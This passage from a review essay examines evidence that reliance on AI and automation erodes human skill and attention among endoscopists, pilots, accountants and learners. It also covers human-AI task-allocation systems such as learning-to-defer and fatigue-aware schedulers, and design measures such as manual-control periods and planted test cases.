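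Researchers could separate the two by showing endoscopists the same recorded examinations before they start using AI and again a year later, while a camera tracks their eyes. An endoscopist who looks straight at an adenoma and passes over it has probably failed to recognise it. One whose eyes never reach it has not searched well enough, although this could also be a loss of skill, because knowing where to look takes practice. Using the same recordings would also rule out changes in patients as an explanation.

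The speed of recovery also helps distinguish reduced effort from lost skill. A reminder or a formal test can restore effort within a day, whereas a lost skill takes practice to rebuild. If an image reader does badly on ordinary AI-free days but scores as well as ever on an unhurried test, the skill is probably intact. A hospital that used only such tests might still overlook a danger to its patients, who depend on how carefully the reader works on an ordinary day.

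A missed tumour harms the patient equally whether the reader withheld effort or lost skill, but the remedies differ. More time or closer supervision might restore effort, while lost skill calls for retraining. Withheld effort can also lead to lost skill, because a reader who stops searching carefully gets less practice.

### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots have worked with reliable automation for much longer than endoscopists. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes an accident at East Midlands airport in England. The crew of an Airbus A321 chose to land by hand in fairly good weather. After a small error, the pilot could not stabilise the approach, let the speed drop too far and struck the runway with the aircraft's tail. Investigators found no fault in the aircraft and identified inadequate manual flying skill as a significant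 factor.

Ebbatson's doctoral research, developed with colleagues into a 2010 journal article, tested pilots of highly automated airliners in a simulator. They flew an approach by hand with uneven engine thrust, then broke off the landing and climbed away. Examiners' ratings of their flying ranged from barely tolerable to exceptional. Total flying hours did not predict any measure of performance, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month kept a steadier airspeed. The correlation was 0.44, which accounts for about 19% of the variation between pilots.

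Ebbatson tested dozens of measures, so some of the weaker links with recent practice may be due to chance. Better pilots may also choose to fly by hand more often, in which case skill would be causing the practice. Some pilots described a "catch 22" in which they risked straying outside the airline's limits if they switched the automation off and losing their skill if they left it on.

A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), found a similar pattern in 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew an approach by hand without computed guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than total experience or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots also make fewer landings of any kind, so the difference cannot be attributed to automation alone.

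*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined control of the aircraft separately from the thinking that flying requires. Sixteen active Boeing 747 pilots flew a simulator while the researchers removed different parts of the automation. The pilots' control was mostly intact, although only two said they ever practised without the autopilot and computed guidance. On the approach to the airport area, they missed 15% of speed targets without either and 8% with the autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

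The pilots had far more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 completed the flight without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point where they should have broken off the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. None of them had recently practised this older method. They could still operate the equipment, so Casner and colleagues attribute the errors to difficulty keeping track of the aircraft's position and what had to happen next.

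The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. The pilots evidently found it easier to notice a problem than to work out what to do about it. When an altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters. Twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots slowed the aircraft until the stall warning went off.

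These results match the retention studies in which mental skills faded faster than physical ones. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no earlier scores, so they could not measure a decline. Some of the tasks may always have been difficult, particularly diagnosing a failure without the usual warnings. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, which is hard to explain by lost practice alone.

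The study also leaves the question of effort open. During the flights, the researchers asked pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about flying or something else. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the flight while the automation is on lose the skill of following it. A simpler explanation is that these pilots made more mistakes because they were distracted that day.

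Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation in a case that Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described in 2018. A company had relied for years on software that automated part of its accounting. When it stopped using the software, its accountants had to do that work themselves and found that they had forgotten the steps, which carelessness alone would not explain.

The accountants' case shows what can happen when an organisation loses automation after years of use. But it is a case study of one organisation, with no test scores from before and after, so it cannot show how much skill each person lost. A company can also lose the ability to do a task because experienced staff leave or written instructions go out of date, even if the remaining staff have lost no skill. An image reader who forgets how a rare tumour looks can get help from a colleague, but only if the colleague has not been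 relying on the same AI.

### People who are still learning

Experiments on learners can randomly assign people to work with or without AI, which makes it much easier to identify the cause of a difference. However, they measure people's failure to acquire a skill rather than the loss of a skill they already had.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial for the AI company Anthropic with 52 software engineers, most of them early in their careers. The engineers were given programming tasks with a software library they did not know, and half of them could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

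Engineers who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. They chose for themselves how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect who was more interested in learning. The AI users learned less from that session, but the quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it could not measure whether they would have caught up after a few weeks of using the library.

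*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in school mathematics. The experiment involved nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to guide them without giving away the answer, and some with only their usual materials. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in an exam that everyone took without AI. These are relative differences, so a student who would have scored 60 out of 100 in the exam after practising without AI would have scored about 50 after practising with the ordinary chatbot.

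Students with the guided tutor did even better in practice, but this large benefit did not carry over to the exam. They scored about the same there as students without AI, so the tutor avoided the harm.

Withheld effort is a weaker explanation in these two experiments than in colonoscopy, because participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI and then all took the same test without it. Working with AI could still have left people less motivated in the test, but more likely the AI did the part of the task they were supposed to learn from.

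Other learners have kept what they gained. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support staff, many of whom received an AI system that suggested replies during chats. During outages, staff who had used the system still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from the suggestions. However, the outages were short, and speed is only one part of good support work. The staff might also have kept up a faster pace for a while without becoming more skilled.

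Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report a lasting benefit from training with AI in colonoscopy. The study compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 examinations each performed without AI after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile polyps, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% compared with 7.1%).

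The difference of about five percentage points in adenoma detection is weak evidence that AI caused the improvement, because Orzeszko and colleagues compared only six endoscopists and did not assign them to the two kinds of training at random. Their interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points looks very precise because the study included 6,000 patients. But they mention that detection rates among trainees range from 14% to 36%. If individual endoscopists' rates typically differ from the average by five points, two groups of three will typically differ by about four points even if their training makes no difference.

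The endoscopists who had trained with AI also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, though inspection time was missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that they learned to look more thoroughly because of frequent alerts during training. If so, AI can build a habit of careful searching in some people, while Budzyń and colleagues suspect that it weakens that habit in others. The difference might depend on whether people first learned to search with or without AI, but no study has compared the two groups directly.

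The kind of help people get may explain why some learners benefit and others do not. A trainee endoscopist who sees a box on the screen still has to move the camera, look at the spot and decide what it is. Support staff see a suggested reply and then learn how the customer responds. In the mathematics and programming experiments, however, people could get the finished answer without working it out. The cover-letter experiment by Lira and colleagues fits this pattern less well, because people learned from just seeing an AI-written letter. A good example may be enough to teach someone the form of a letter but not how to solve an equation.

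### What each finding can show about lasting loss

To show that automation causes a lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to measure people's unaided work before they start using it, compare them with similar people who never use it, and test both groups again some time after the automation is removed. None of these studies does all three. The following table ranks them by how much they can show about lasting loss, not by how well researchers carried them out.

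| Rank | Evidence | Result | Main limitation on this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norwegian endoscopists (Pedersen and colleagues) | No clear loss after AI was gone | No comparison group; small polyps not counted |
| 2 | Japanese endoscopists (Okumura and colleagues) | No decline in unaided work over three years | One centre, which was still using AI |
| 3 | Polish endoscopists (Budzyń and colleagues) | Lower unaided detection within three months | AI still in use; patients changed |
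| 4 | Airline pilots (Haslbeck and Hoermann, Ebbatson, Casner and colleagues) | Worse flying with less recent practice; weak navigation | No earlier scores for the same pilots |
| 5 | Accountants (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues) | Routines lost after years of automation | One company; no test scores |
| 6 | Learners in programming and mathematics | Less learned with AI | No earlier skill to lose; tests came soon afterwards |

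The Norwegian trial measured the same people before they used AI and for months after they stopped. Its result makes a large, lasting loss of skill unlikely for those six experienced endoscopists, but a fall of a few points is still possible. The AI did not improve their detection while they used it, which suggests that they did not depend on it much, so their skill may have been at little risk. An AI that does more of the work could have a larger effect.

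The Polish result is more worrying but is weaker evidence about whether any loss of skill is permanent, because the endoscopists were still using AI when the researchers measured their unaided work. Sánchez classifies before-and-after comparisons like this as signals, which suggest hypotheses but do not establish an effect. The experiments on learners come last only because they address a different question, whether AI can cause people to learn less in the first place, and they give the strongest evidence that it can.

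Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which every endoscopist works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. But if AI leaves a lasting effect, endoscopists who use it first will carry that effect into their period without it. A trial could avoid this by randomly giving AI to some endoscopists for a year and withholding it from others. Both groups would read the same kinds of recorded examinations before the trial, on the day the AI is switched off, and again after three months of ordinary work without AI. If the AI group did worse on the first day but later caught up, the loss would be temporary. If the gap remained, it would be much harder to attribute to a brief lapse in effort.

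## Systems that estimate the operator's state and assign work by it

In the examples so far, the reader or the hospital chose which scans went to the AI. Software could make that choice scan by scan, and adjust it as the reader tires, starts to trust the AI too much or loses practice. Researchers have mostly designed such systems around fatigue, reliability and trust, which can change within a session, and only a few designs include skill.

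### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training a system to decide, case by case, whether it or a human should answer. A deferred case goes to the human, so deferring is the opposite of delegating. Papers on this method call the delegation level "coverage".

Ideally, the system defers a scan to the reader if the reader's chance of being right is at least as high as the AI's confidence in its own best answer. To learn this rule, it needs past scans with both the correct diagnosis and the reader's answer. Developers cannot train a neural network directly on the number of errors, because a small adjustment to the network usually leaves that number unchanged. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag got around this in 2020 by adding "defer" to the AI's list of possible answers. Training raises the score of the correct diagnosis on every scan, and also the score of "defer" on scans the reader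 got right.

With enough data, the scores lead to the same decisions as the ideal rule. If a is the reader's chance of being right, "defer" gets a share of a / (1 + a), and each diagnosis gets its own probability divided by 1 + a. Suppose the AI gives a scan a 70% chance of being healthy and a 30% chance of showing disease, and the reader is right on 80% of such scans. The shares are 0.39 for healthy, 0.17 for diseased and 0.44 for "defer". The scan goes to the reader because "defer" has the largest share.

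The standard method models the reader's chance of being right as depending on the scan but not on the time of day. The training data mix answers from all hours, so the system learns the reader's average. Suppose the reader gets one kind of scan right 95% of the time in the morning and 75% in the afternoon, while the AI is right on 80%. The reader's average is 85%, so a standard system sends these scans to the reader all day. A system that used the time of day would give the afternoon scans to the AI and raise overall accuracy from 85% to 87.5%. If the AI were right on only 70%, using the time would not help, because the reader would be more accurate all day. Mou and colleagues point out that tracking the human helps only if the human's accuracy is sometimes higher than the AI's and sometimes lower.

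### Planning ahead

Reading each scan also leaves the reader more tired for the next one. A Markov decision process can account for this fatigue. It has a state (such as the current scan and the number the reader has already read), a set of actions (assign the scan to the reader or to the AI), the probabilities of each next state after each action, and a reward, such as one point for every right answer. "Markov" means that the current state includes everything about the past that matters for the future. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy earns the most reward over the whole session, even if that sometimes means a slightly lower reward on the next scan. A constrained Markov decision process adds limits, such as a maximum number of scans for the reader.

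In a partially observable Markov decision process, the system cannot observe the state directly and must infer it from signals. For example, it can estimate an operator's trust from whether the operator accepts its advice. The system keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. It updates this belief after every signal and uses it to choose its actions.

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) uses planning to decide when a treatment system should hand over to a clinician. The method compares the patient's long-term outcome if the system defers now with the outcome if it continues. It models the clinician's way of deciding as fixed while the patient's condition changes.

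### FALCON counts the reader's cases

Zhang and colleagues apply a constrained Markov decision process to a human who tires. Their system, FALCON, is the one described earlier that counts the human's cases. Its state is that count plus the current image. After the warm-up, human accuracy declines along an S-shaped curve to a floor. With the parameters of their first example and a session of 100 cases, accuracy after n cases is:

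First 5 cases: 0.9 + 0.1 × (n / 5)²

After that: 0.7 + 0.3 / (1 + exp(0.1 × (n − 37.5)))

| Cases the reader has taken | Reader's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.96 |
| 37.5 | 0.85 |
| 44 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.70 |

An AI that is right on 80% of cases should therefore take over after the reader has read about 44. Together they get about 85 of the 100 cases right, compared with 81 for the reader alone and 80 for the AI alone. The AI could also take its 56 cases first or in between with the same result, because in the model the reader neither tires nor recovers while the AI works.

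Planning matters more when the AI is better at some scans than others. Suppose the AI gets 95% of 60 easy scans right and 57.5% of 40 hard ones, which is still 80% overall, while the reader's accuracy depends only on the curve. A system that picks whoever is more accurate on the current scan gives the reader some easy scans early, when the reader is right more than 95% of the time. This system gets about 92.6 of 100 scans right. A system that plans ahead saves the reader for the 40 hard scans and gets 94.3 right. Real readers would also find many of these scans hard, and hard scans would probably tire them more. FALCON's count does not include this extra fatigue.

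FALCON learns its policy by trial and error in simulated sessions, using PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that gradually makes choices more likely if they led to more right answers. Zhang and colleagues also set lower and upper limits on the human's share of the work. A penalty on deferring grows if the policy defers to the human too often, until the share falls, and another penalty pushes the share back up if it defers too seldom. To get a delegation level of about 0.4, they set the limits at 55% and 65%. To show why workload matters, they cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the usual 50.

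They compared FALCON with four earlier methods on a benchmark of four image collections, using simulated humans with randomly drawn fatigue curves. The scores below are percent accuracy, averaged over all delegation levels from 0 to 1.

| Images | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Colon tissue | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Mouse bone under a microscope | 84.6 | 86.1 |
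| Photographs labelled by emotion | 63.3 | 64.4 |

On the everyday photographs, FALCON's advantage grew with fatigue. When all methods were trained and tested on the same fatigue pattern, FALCON led by 0.8 points with humans who stayed accurate, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. It also led on fatigue patterns it hadn't been trained on. To check that planning was responsible, Zhang and colleagues gave an earlier method the same kind of memory for past cases but no planning. The memory improved that method's results when the AI did most of the work but worsened them when the human did, and FALCON outperformed it throughout.

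These figures show how well FALCON performs if people tire as its curves predict. The simulated humans followed the same family of curves FALCON was trained on, and the earlier methods assume that people do not tire. Zhang and colleagues did not compare FALCON with a simple rule that shifts work to the AI after a fixed number of cases, which a hospital could introduce without training a model.

Another test of FALCON used a fatigue curve from a 1997 mammography study, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. FALCON again did best, but the humans were still simulated, and they were labelling colon tissue rather than reading mammograms.

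### Inferring a decline from recent answers

Mou and colleagues' system uses a neural network that processes the session's images in order and keeps a memory of what has happened, so it does not need a formula for fatigue. Before each decision, the network also receives whether the human's last checked answer was right, but it gets this feedback only for cases it has deferred. A simpler version has no memory and learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the session.

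For image labelling, Mou and colleagues simulated three humans whose accuracy followed that of real online workers. They chose the three from a group of 18 workers, out of 2,571, whose accuracy dropped greatly during a session. The 18 included the nine described earlier. They then replayed the workers' 200 real answers in their original order.

| Worker's accuracy during the session | Standard method (simulated) | System with memory (simulated) | Gain with real answers (95% interval) |
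|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect, then a sharp fall | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.8 points (1.7 to 6.0) |
| A brief lapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points (0.5 to 3.3) |
| Gradual rise, later decline | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points (−0.3 to 1.9) |

The version without memory did about as well in the simulations, and the gains of the two versions ranged from 0.9 to 3.5 points.

The replay is a useful test because real people make more mistakes on some images than on others, while the simulated workers made mistakes at random. But Mou and colleagues had built each worker's accuracy curve from the same 200 answers they replayed. The system had already been trained on when that worker's accuracy would fall, so the replay cannot test whether it would work for the same person on another day.

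The learned timing produced most of the gain. Withholding all feedback about right and wrong answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped somewhat more when the simulated human departed from the expected pattern, adding up to 0.58 points during an unexpected drop of 15 percentage points. In another test, sessions ran ten images longer than in training. When one worker's accuracy on those extra images was ten points lower than expected, the system with memory did 1.6 points worse than the standard method.

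For chest X-rays, the measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with a finding gets a higher score than one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Average AUROC rose from 0.792 with the standard method to 0.837 without memory and 0.836 with it. In a second simulation, based on an emergency department, it rose from 0.774 to about 0.807.

The radiologist in these tests was also simulated. Mou and colleagues took the weekly pattern from the Basel study of residents' reports and scaled it to the accuracy of real radiologists, between 69.5% and 88.5%. These changes were too small to affect who should read which image, so the team amplified them until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. This stress test, as they call it, shows that the system can follow a reader whose accuracy varies widely, but it also suggests that a hospital with ordinary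 readers might gain little.

FALCON assumes that the cases the AI takes do not tire the human. The experiments by Mou and colleagues instead assume that human accuracy depends only on position in the session, so it declines just as fast when the AI takes every case. A reader who supervises the AI could tire at any rate between these two, or faster than either if watching the AI is more tiring than reading.

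### Adjusting explanations to trust and workload

A system can change how much it explains instead of changing who does the work. The controller in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) does this based on its estimates of the operator's trust and workload. Online participants searched 15 simulated buildings per mission. Before each search, a robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. Half of the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time.

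The robot could give its report alone, add a bar showing the sensor reading, or add both the bar and seven thermal images from inside the building. Participants who had only the report should not have followed a recommendation of light armour, because there was still a 30% chance of gunmen. Light armour therefore took 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 for heavy armour. Participants did not know how often the robot was wrong.

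Akash and colleagues model trust and workload as hidden states, each with two levels. They assume that trust affects only whether people follow the advice, and that workload affects only how long they take to respond. They estimated the model using data from 196 people. The estimated average response time was 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload, and a response slower than about 1.2 seconds suggests high workload.

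People in the high-trust state followed the advice 97.9% of the time, and people in the low-trust state rejected it 99.7% of the time. If the controller's estimated probability of high trust is 87% before a decision, one rejection lowers it to 13%. The model's "trust" is therefore almost the same as reliance. Someone who trusts the robot in general but rejects its advice after seeing a gunman in the thermal images would count as having low trust.

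The controller chooses the level of explanation that best balances good decisions against fast ones, and its designer sets the weights. With equal weights, it never shows the thermal images, because they take too long to study. With 91% or 95% of the weight on good decisions, it shows them when it estimates that trust is almost certainly high, so that people can check whether the robot is wrong.

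Akash and colleagues tested three such controllers on 197 new participants, not counting those excluded for very slow responses. Always showing the images led to the best decisions and the slowest responses. With all three controllers, decision quality and response times were between those for the least and the most detailed reports. The controller with 91% of the weight on decisions led to better but slower decisions than always showing the sensor bar. The controllers let a designer choose a compromise, but none improved both decisions and speed over every fixed level. Showing the images for a random half of the buildings might also have produced a compromise, but the experiments did not test that.

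The paper also acknowledges other weaknesses in the model. Trust and workload may affect each other, and the data came from missions in which the level of explanation stayed fixed, whereas the controller sometimes changes it between buildings. The driving model by Jeevanandam and Jain ties reliance less closely to trust, but it does not control the car's behaviour.

A more recent system chooses what kind of help to give. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), people chose exercises for fictitious characters. At each question, the system could give no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or help on request. It learned from the records of 142 earlier participants and based its choices partly on the AI's uncertainty and how much each person enjoys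 effortful thinking.

The policy trained for accuracy mostly withheld help where the AI was wrong and gave a recommendation with an explanation where it was right. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, this policy led to more correct answers than always giving a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, participants who enjoy effortful thinking got 75% of answers right under the policy, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone. These results are stronger evidence than the simulations, though the task was short and the AI was simulated.

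### Can the system see the operator recover?

A system that learns about the reader only from the cases it defers to them gets no new information once it stops deferring. Suppose it assigns all scans to the AI because the reader is tired. The reader takes a break and returns fully alert, but the system has no new answers from the reader, so it can't detect this and still assigns every scan to the AI.

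Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case just to gather feedback, as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) does. That method keeps learning while in use, and its tests included experts whose availability and strengths changed over time.

For fatigue, such checks may be too slow. Suppose the reader is right 73% of the time when tired and 95% after a break, and the system initially considers tired and rested equally likely. It needs about 18 checked answers on average to become 95% sure that the reader has recovered. If it defers five of the day's 100 scans as checks, that takes more than three days, and the reader will have tired and recovered several times by then. The system also needs prompt feedback on each answer, which is often unavailable in image reading.

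FALCON needs no feedback while in use, but its count never goes down during a session, so it cannot account for recovery during a lunch break. The factory models described earlier would partly fix this, because they use the length of a break to predict recovery and need no answers from the reader. Their predictions would still be wrong for anyone who spent the break answering urgent calls.

### Records of individual workers

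A system that tracks a reader's reliability has to record when that person was right and wrong. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using the records only for decisions about deferral. The trust controller's records carry a similar risk, since a manager could use them to rank people by how quickly they respond or how often they obey the machine.

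Such rankings would be unreliable as well as intrusive. A reader who is right on 90% of scans will often score anywhere between 81% and 99% on a set of 40 by chance. Readers who know that slow answers count against them might also hurry, and the controller would classify their faster answers as a sign of low workload.

Errors in the estimates can also affect patients. When a system rates a reader as unreliable, it gives more scans to the AI, so fewer people see the cases the AI gets wrong. Mou and colleagues therefore argue that experts should always be able to override it.

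### Allocators that count future skill

FALCON's reward counts only right answers in the current session, so it leaves out the benefit of practice that would make the reader better next year. In the worked example, the reader gets 44 of every 100 cases when the AI is right 80% of the time, but only 30 when the AI is right 90% of the time. The reader also gets only 30 if the AI stays at 80% and the reader's accuracy falls by ten percentage points throughout the curve. The system would then respond to lost skill by removing more practice, which automates the feedback that Huang and Vishnoi describe. Tsim and colleagues similarly argue that medical trainees' acts of delegation may each be reasonable but together erode their skill.

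FALCON's lower limit on the human's share could guarantee some practice, although Zhang and colleagues use it to control the delegation level. In the same example, giving the reader 60 cases instead of 44 would reduce the number of right answers by about 0.7 per 100. A hospital could decide whether the practice is worth that loss, but it could not use the model to work out how much skill the extra 16 cases would preserve.

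Tomašev and colleagues propose software that tracks what junior staff can do and gives them tasks at the edge of their ability. They prefer this to having people watch an AI agent work. They have no results yet.

Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, include skill in a Markov decision process. A worker has either low or high skill and faces training, repetitive or novel tasks. A low-skilled worker who does a training task by hand earns 10 units and has a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled. Giving the task to the AI earns 15 units, but the worker learns nothing. Using the AI on a repetitive task also earns 5 units more than working by hand, which gives only a 5% chance of becoming highly skilled.

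The best policy gives low-skilled workers the training tasks and gives the AI the repetitive ones. This is because, with the paper's discount factor of 0.9, doing a training task by hand is worthwhile if high skill adds more than 5 / (0.9 × 0.3) = 18.5 units to the worker's future rewards, while for a repetitive task the threshold is 5 / (0.9 × 0.05) = 111 units.

Nearly all the value of skill in this model comes from novel tasks, where the reward is 100 units for a highly skilled worker and 1 for the AI. If the AI could do these tasks as well as the worker, skill would be worth less than 18.5 units and the best policy would include no practice. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that skill jumps between two levels, whereas an image reader's skill changes gradually. The policy also optimises for the worker, while a hospital would have to consider patients' interest in having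 someone who can catch the AI's mistakes.

Employers have their own reason to keep workers in practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm over two periods, where involving the worker more lowers output in the first but preserves skill for the second. The worker can also leave for a job that builds more skill, so a firm that sends most of the work to AI risks losing the person it needs when the AI fails.

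Some systems leave the decision to the human but choose what information the human sees, which also affects what the human learns. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) describes a trade-off between showing people information they can already use and information they could learn to use. In *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026), an AI recommends diagnostic tests to a doctor. If it always recommends chest X-rays and blood cultures, the doctor never learns what oxygen readings can predict. An AI whose recommendations are too uniform can do arbitrarily worse than one that varies them at first.

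For tasks where a person and a machine share the controls, such as performance driving, *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes assistance that accounts for its effect on the user's learning. The method estimates what the user is ready to learn without explicitly modelling how help changes learning.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this kind of aim on people by training a second policy, alongside the one for accuracy, to maximise what participants could do without help afterwards. In the first experiment, participants who get less enjoyment from effortful thinking learned more with this policy than with the accuracy policy, but not detectably more than people who always received a recommendation and an explanation. The other participants showed no clear difference. In the larger second experiment, the policy had no significant advantage in either group.

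Buçinca and colleagues attribute this partly to a weak signal, since they measured learning with only six questions at the end, and partly to the fact that no form of help reliably improves learning. The signal would be even weaker in a hospital, because readers' skill changes slowly.

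## Design choices that protect attention and skill

A hospital can also protect its readers without continuously estimating their condition. It can decide which part of a reading the AI does, when the reader works alone, and when the AI's answer appears. Researchers have tested several measures for attention and trust, but the evidence for measures that protect skill is mostly indirect.

### Which part of the job to automate

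Engineers often divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An AI for mammograms could mark suspicious areas, estimate the probability of cancer, recommend that the woman come back for more tests, or send her the appointment. The degree of automation is higher if the system covers later stages or does more within a stage.

Onnasch et al. (2014), a meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning discuss, combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, it calculated how well the designs' ranking by degree of automation agreed with their ranking by performance, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). With more automation, performance tended to be better while the automation worked (average 0.51) but worse after it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). People also tended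 to know less about what was going on (−0.29).

The conflict was sharpest, with averages of 0.68 and −0.90, in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. People who still choose the action themselves have a reason to keep track of the situation, which would help them when the automation stops. However, the −0.90 average appears to rest on only two experiments, and rankings do not measure how large the differences were. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

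For the image reader, the result favours an AI that gives a probability and leaves the decision about further tests to the reader. The hospital would save less time and would still be exposed to errors at the earlier stages. In the eye-tracking study described earlier, the AI only marked suspicious areas, yet readers overlooked many more cancers when the AI had not marked them.

### Ten minutes of manual control

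Another way to keep operators attentive is to give the automated task back to them for a short time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), using three 30-minute sessions with a flight simulation much like the one from 1993. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges from the automation for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. A control group left the gauges automated throughout.

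Everyone detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that had a manual period detected significantly more failures after it than before, even though the automation was running again. The benefit appeared within the remaining 40 minutes of the experiment, so the results don't establish whether it would last until the next day.

The measure takes away ten minutes of automation in every 90. Returning the task only to poor monitors takes away less, but a hospital that wanted to do this would first need to know which readers were missing the AI's errors. The experiment also doesn't show why the measure helped. Handling the gauges may have reminded people what a fault looks like, or any change of activity may have made them more alert. A hospital could test both explanations by having some readers interpret a few scans without the AI halfway through a session and others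 take a break of the same length.

### Training that includes failures

Telling operators that a system makes mistakes does little to change how they check it, but letting them experience the mistakes works better. During training on the simulated life-support system in Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), some of the 24 participants received wrong diagnoses from the automated aid. They later checked more of the readings needed to verify its advice, but the training did not completely prevent people from following a wrong diagnosis.

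Practice with automation failures seems to protect people only against the kind of failure they have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave some participants practice with missed alarms and only warned the others that failures might occur. Those who had practised checked more carefully for faults that raised no alarm and overlooked fewer of them. They were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses, and followed wrong ones just as often as the others. Someone who reads medical scans and whose training included only the AI's false alarms might therefore remain unprepared for the tumours it misses.

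This training acts partly on trust. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey compared people who met a failure after shorter or longer experience with an aid. They found that failures affected how people used the aid more than the experience before them did. But the trust models predict that this effect will fade. In Guo and Yang's model, with gains of 20 and 50 and both counters starting at 50, trust is 0.33 after ten training cases that include five failures and 0.83 after ten without any. After 100 further cases that all look right, trust is 0.88 with the training failures and 0.98 without them. After 1,000, the two figures are nearly the same. If real readers behave like this, a single session before the AI arrives will not protect them for long, and the hospital will need to repeat it.

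### Planted test cases

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10% to 30% or 40% only because fewer images contained a target. The main cause is that people require stronger evidence before reporting a target. Fewer than one in a hundred screening mammograms shows cancer. An accurate AI's mistakes are also rare, so a reader who supervises one faces the same difficulty in catching them.

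Airports insert pictures of weapons into real X-ray images of luggage, a method called threat image projection. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, security officers then see threats more often and get feedback that real work almost never provides. Airports can also measure how many of the inserted threats each officer detects.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of planted cases. Students searched for a letter T among Ls. Each block had 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and students received no feedback on them. In one version of the experiment, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays through a block, all containing a T, and showed students afterwards where it was. Students found more of the ordinary Ts in that block than in a block without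 planted displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

With the planted displays included, a quarter of the displays the students saw contained a target. Later experiments indicated that this apparent frequency of targets, more than the feedback, produced the benefit. When students searched for both a T and an O, they improved more on the letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that their eyes went more readily to shapes like the planted ones, but that they did not inspect more of the display. A hospital that planted only examples of common cancers might therefore do little to improve detection of rare ones.

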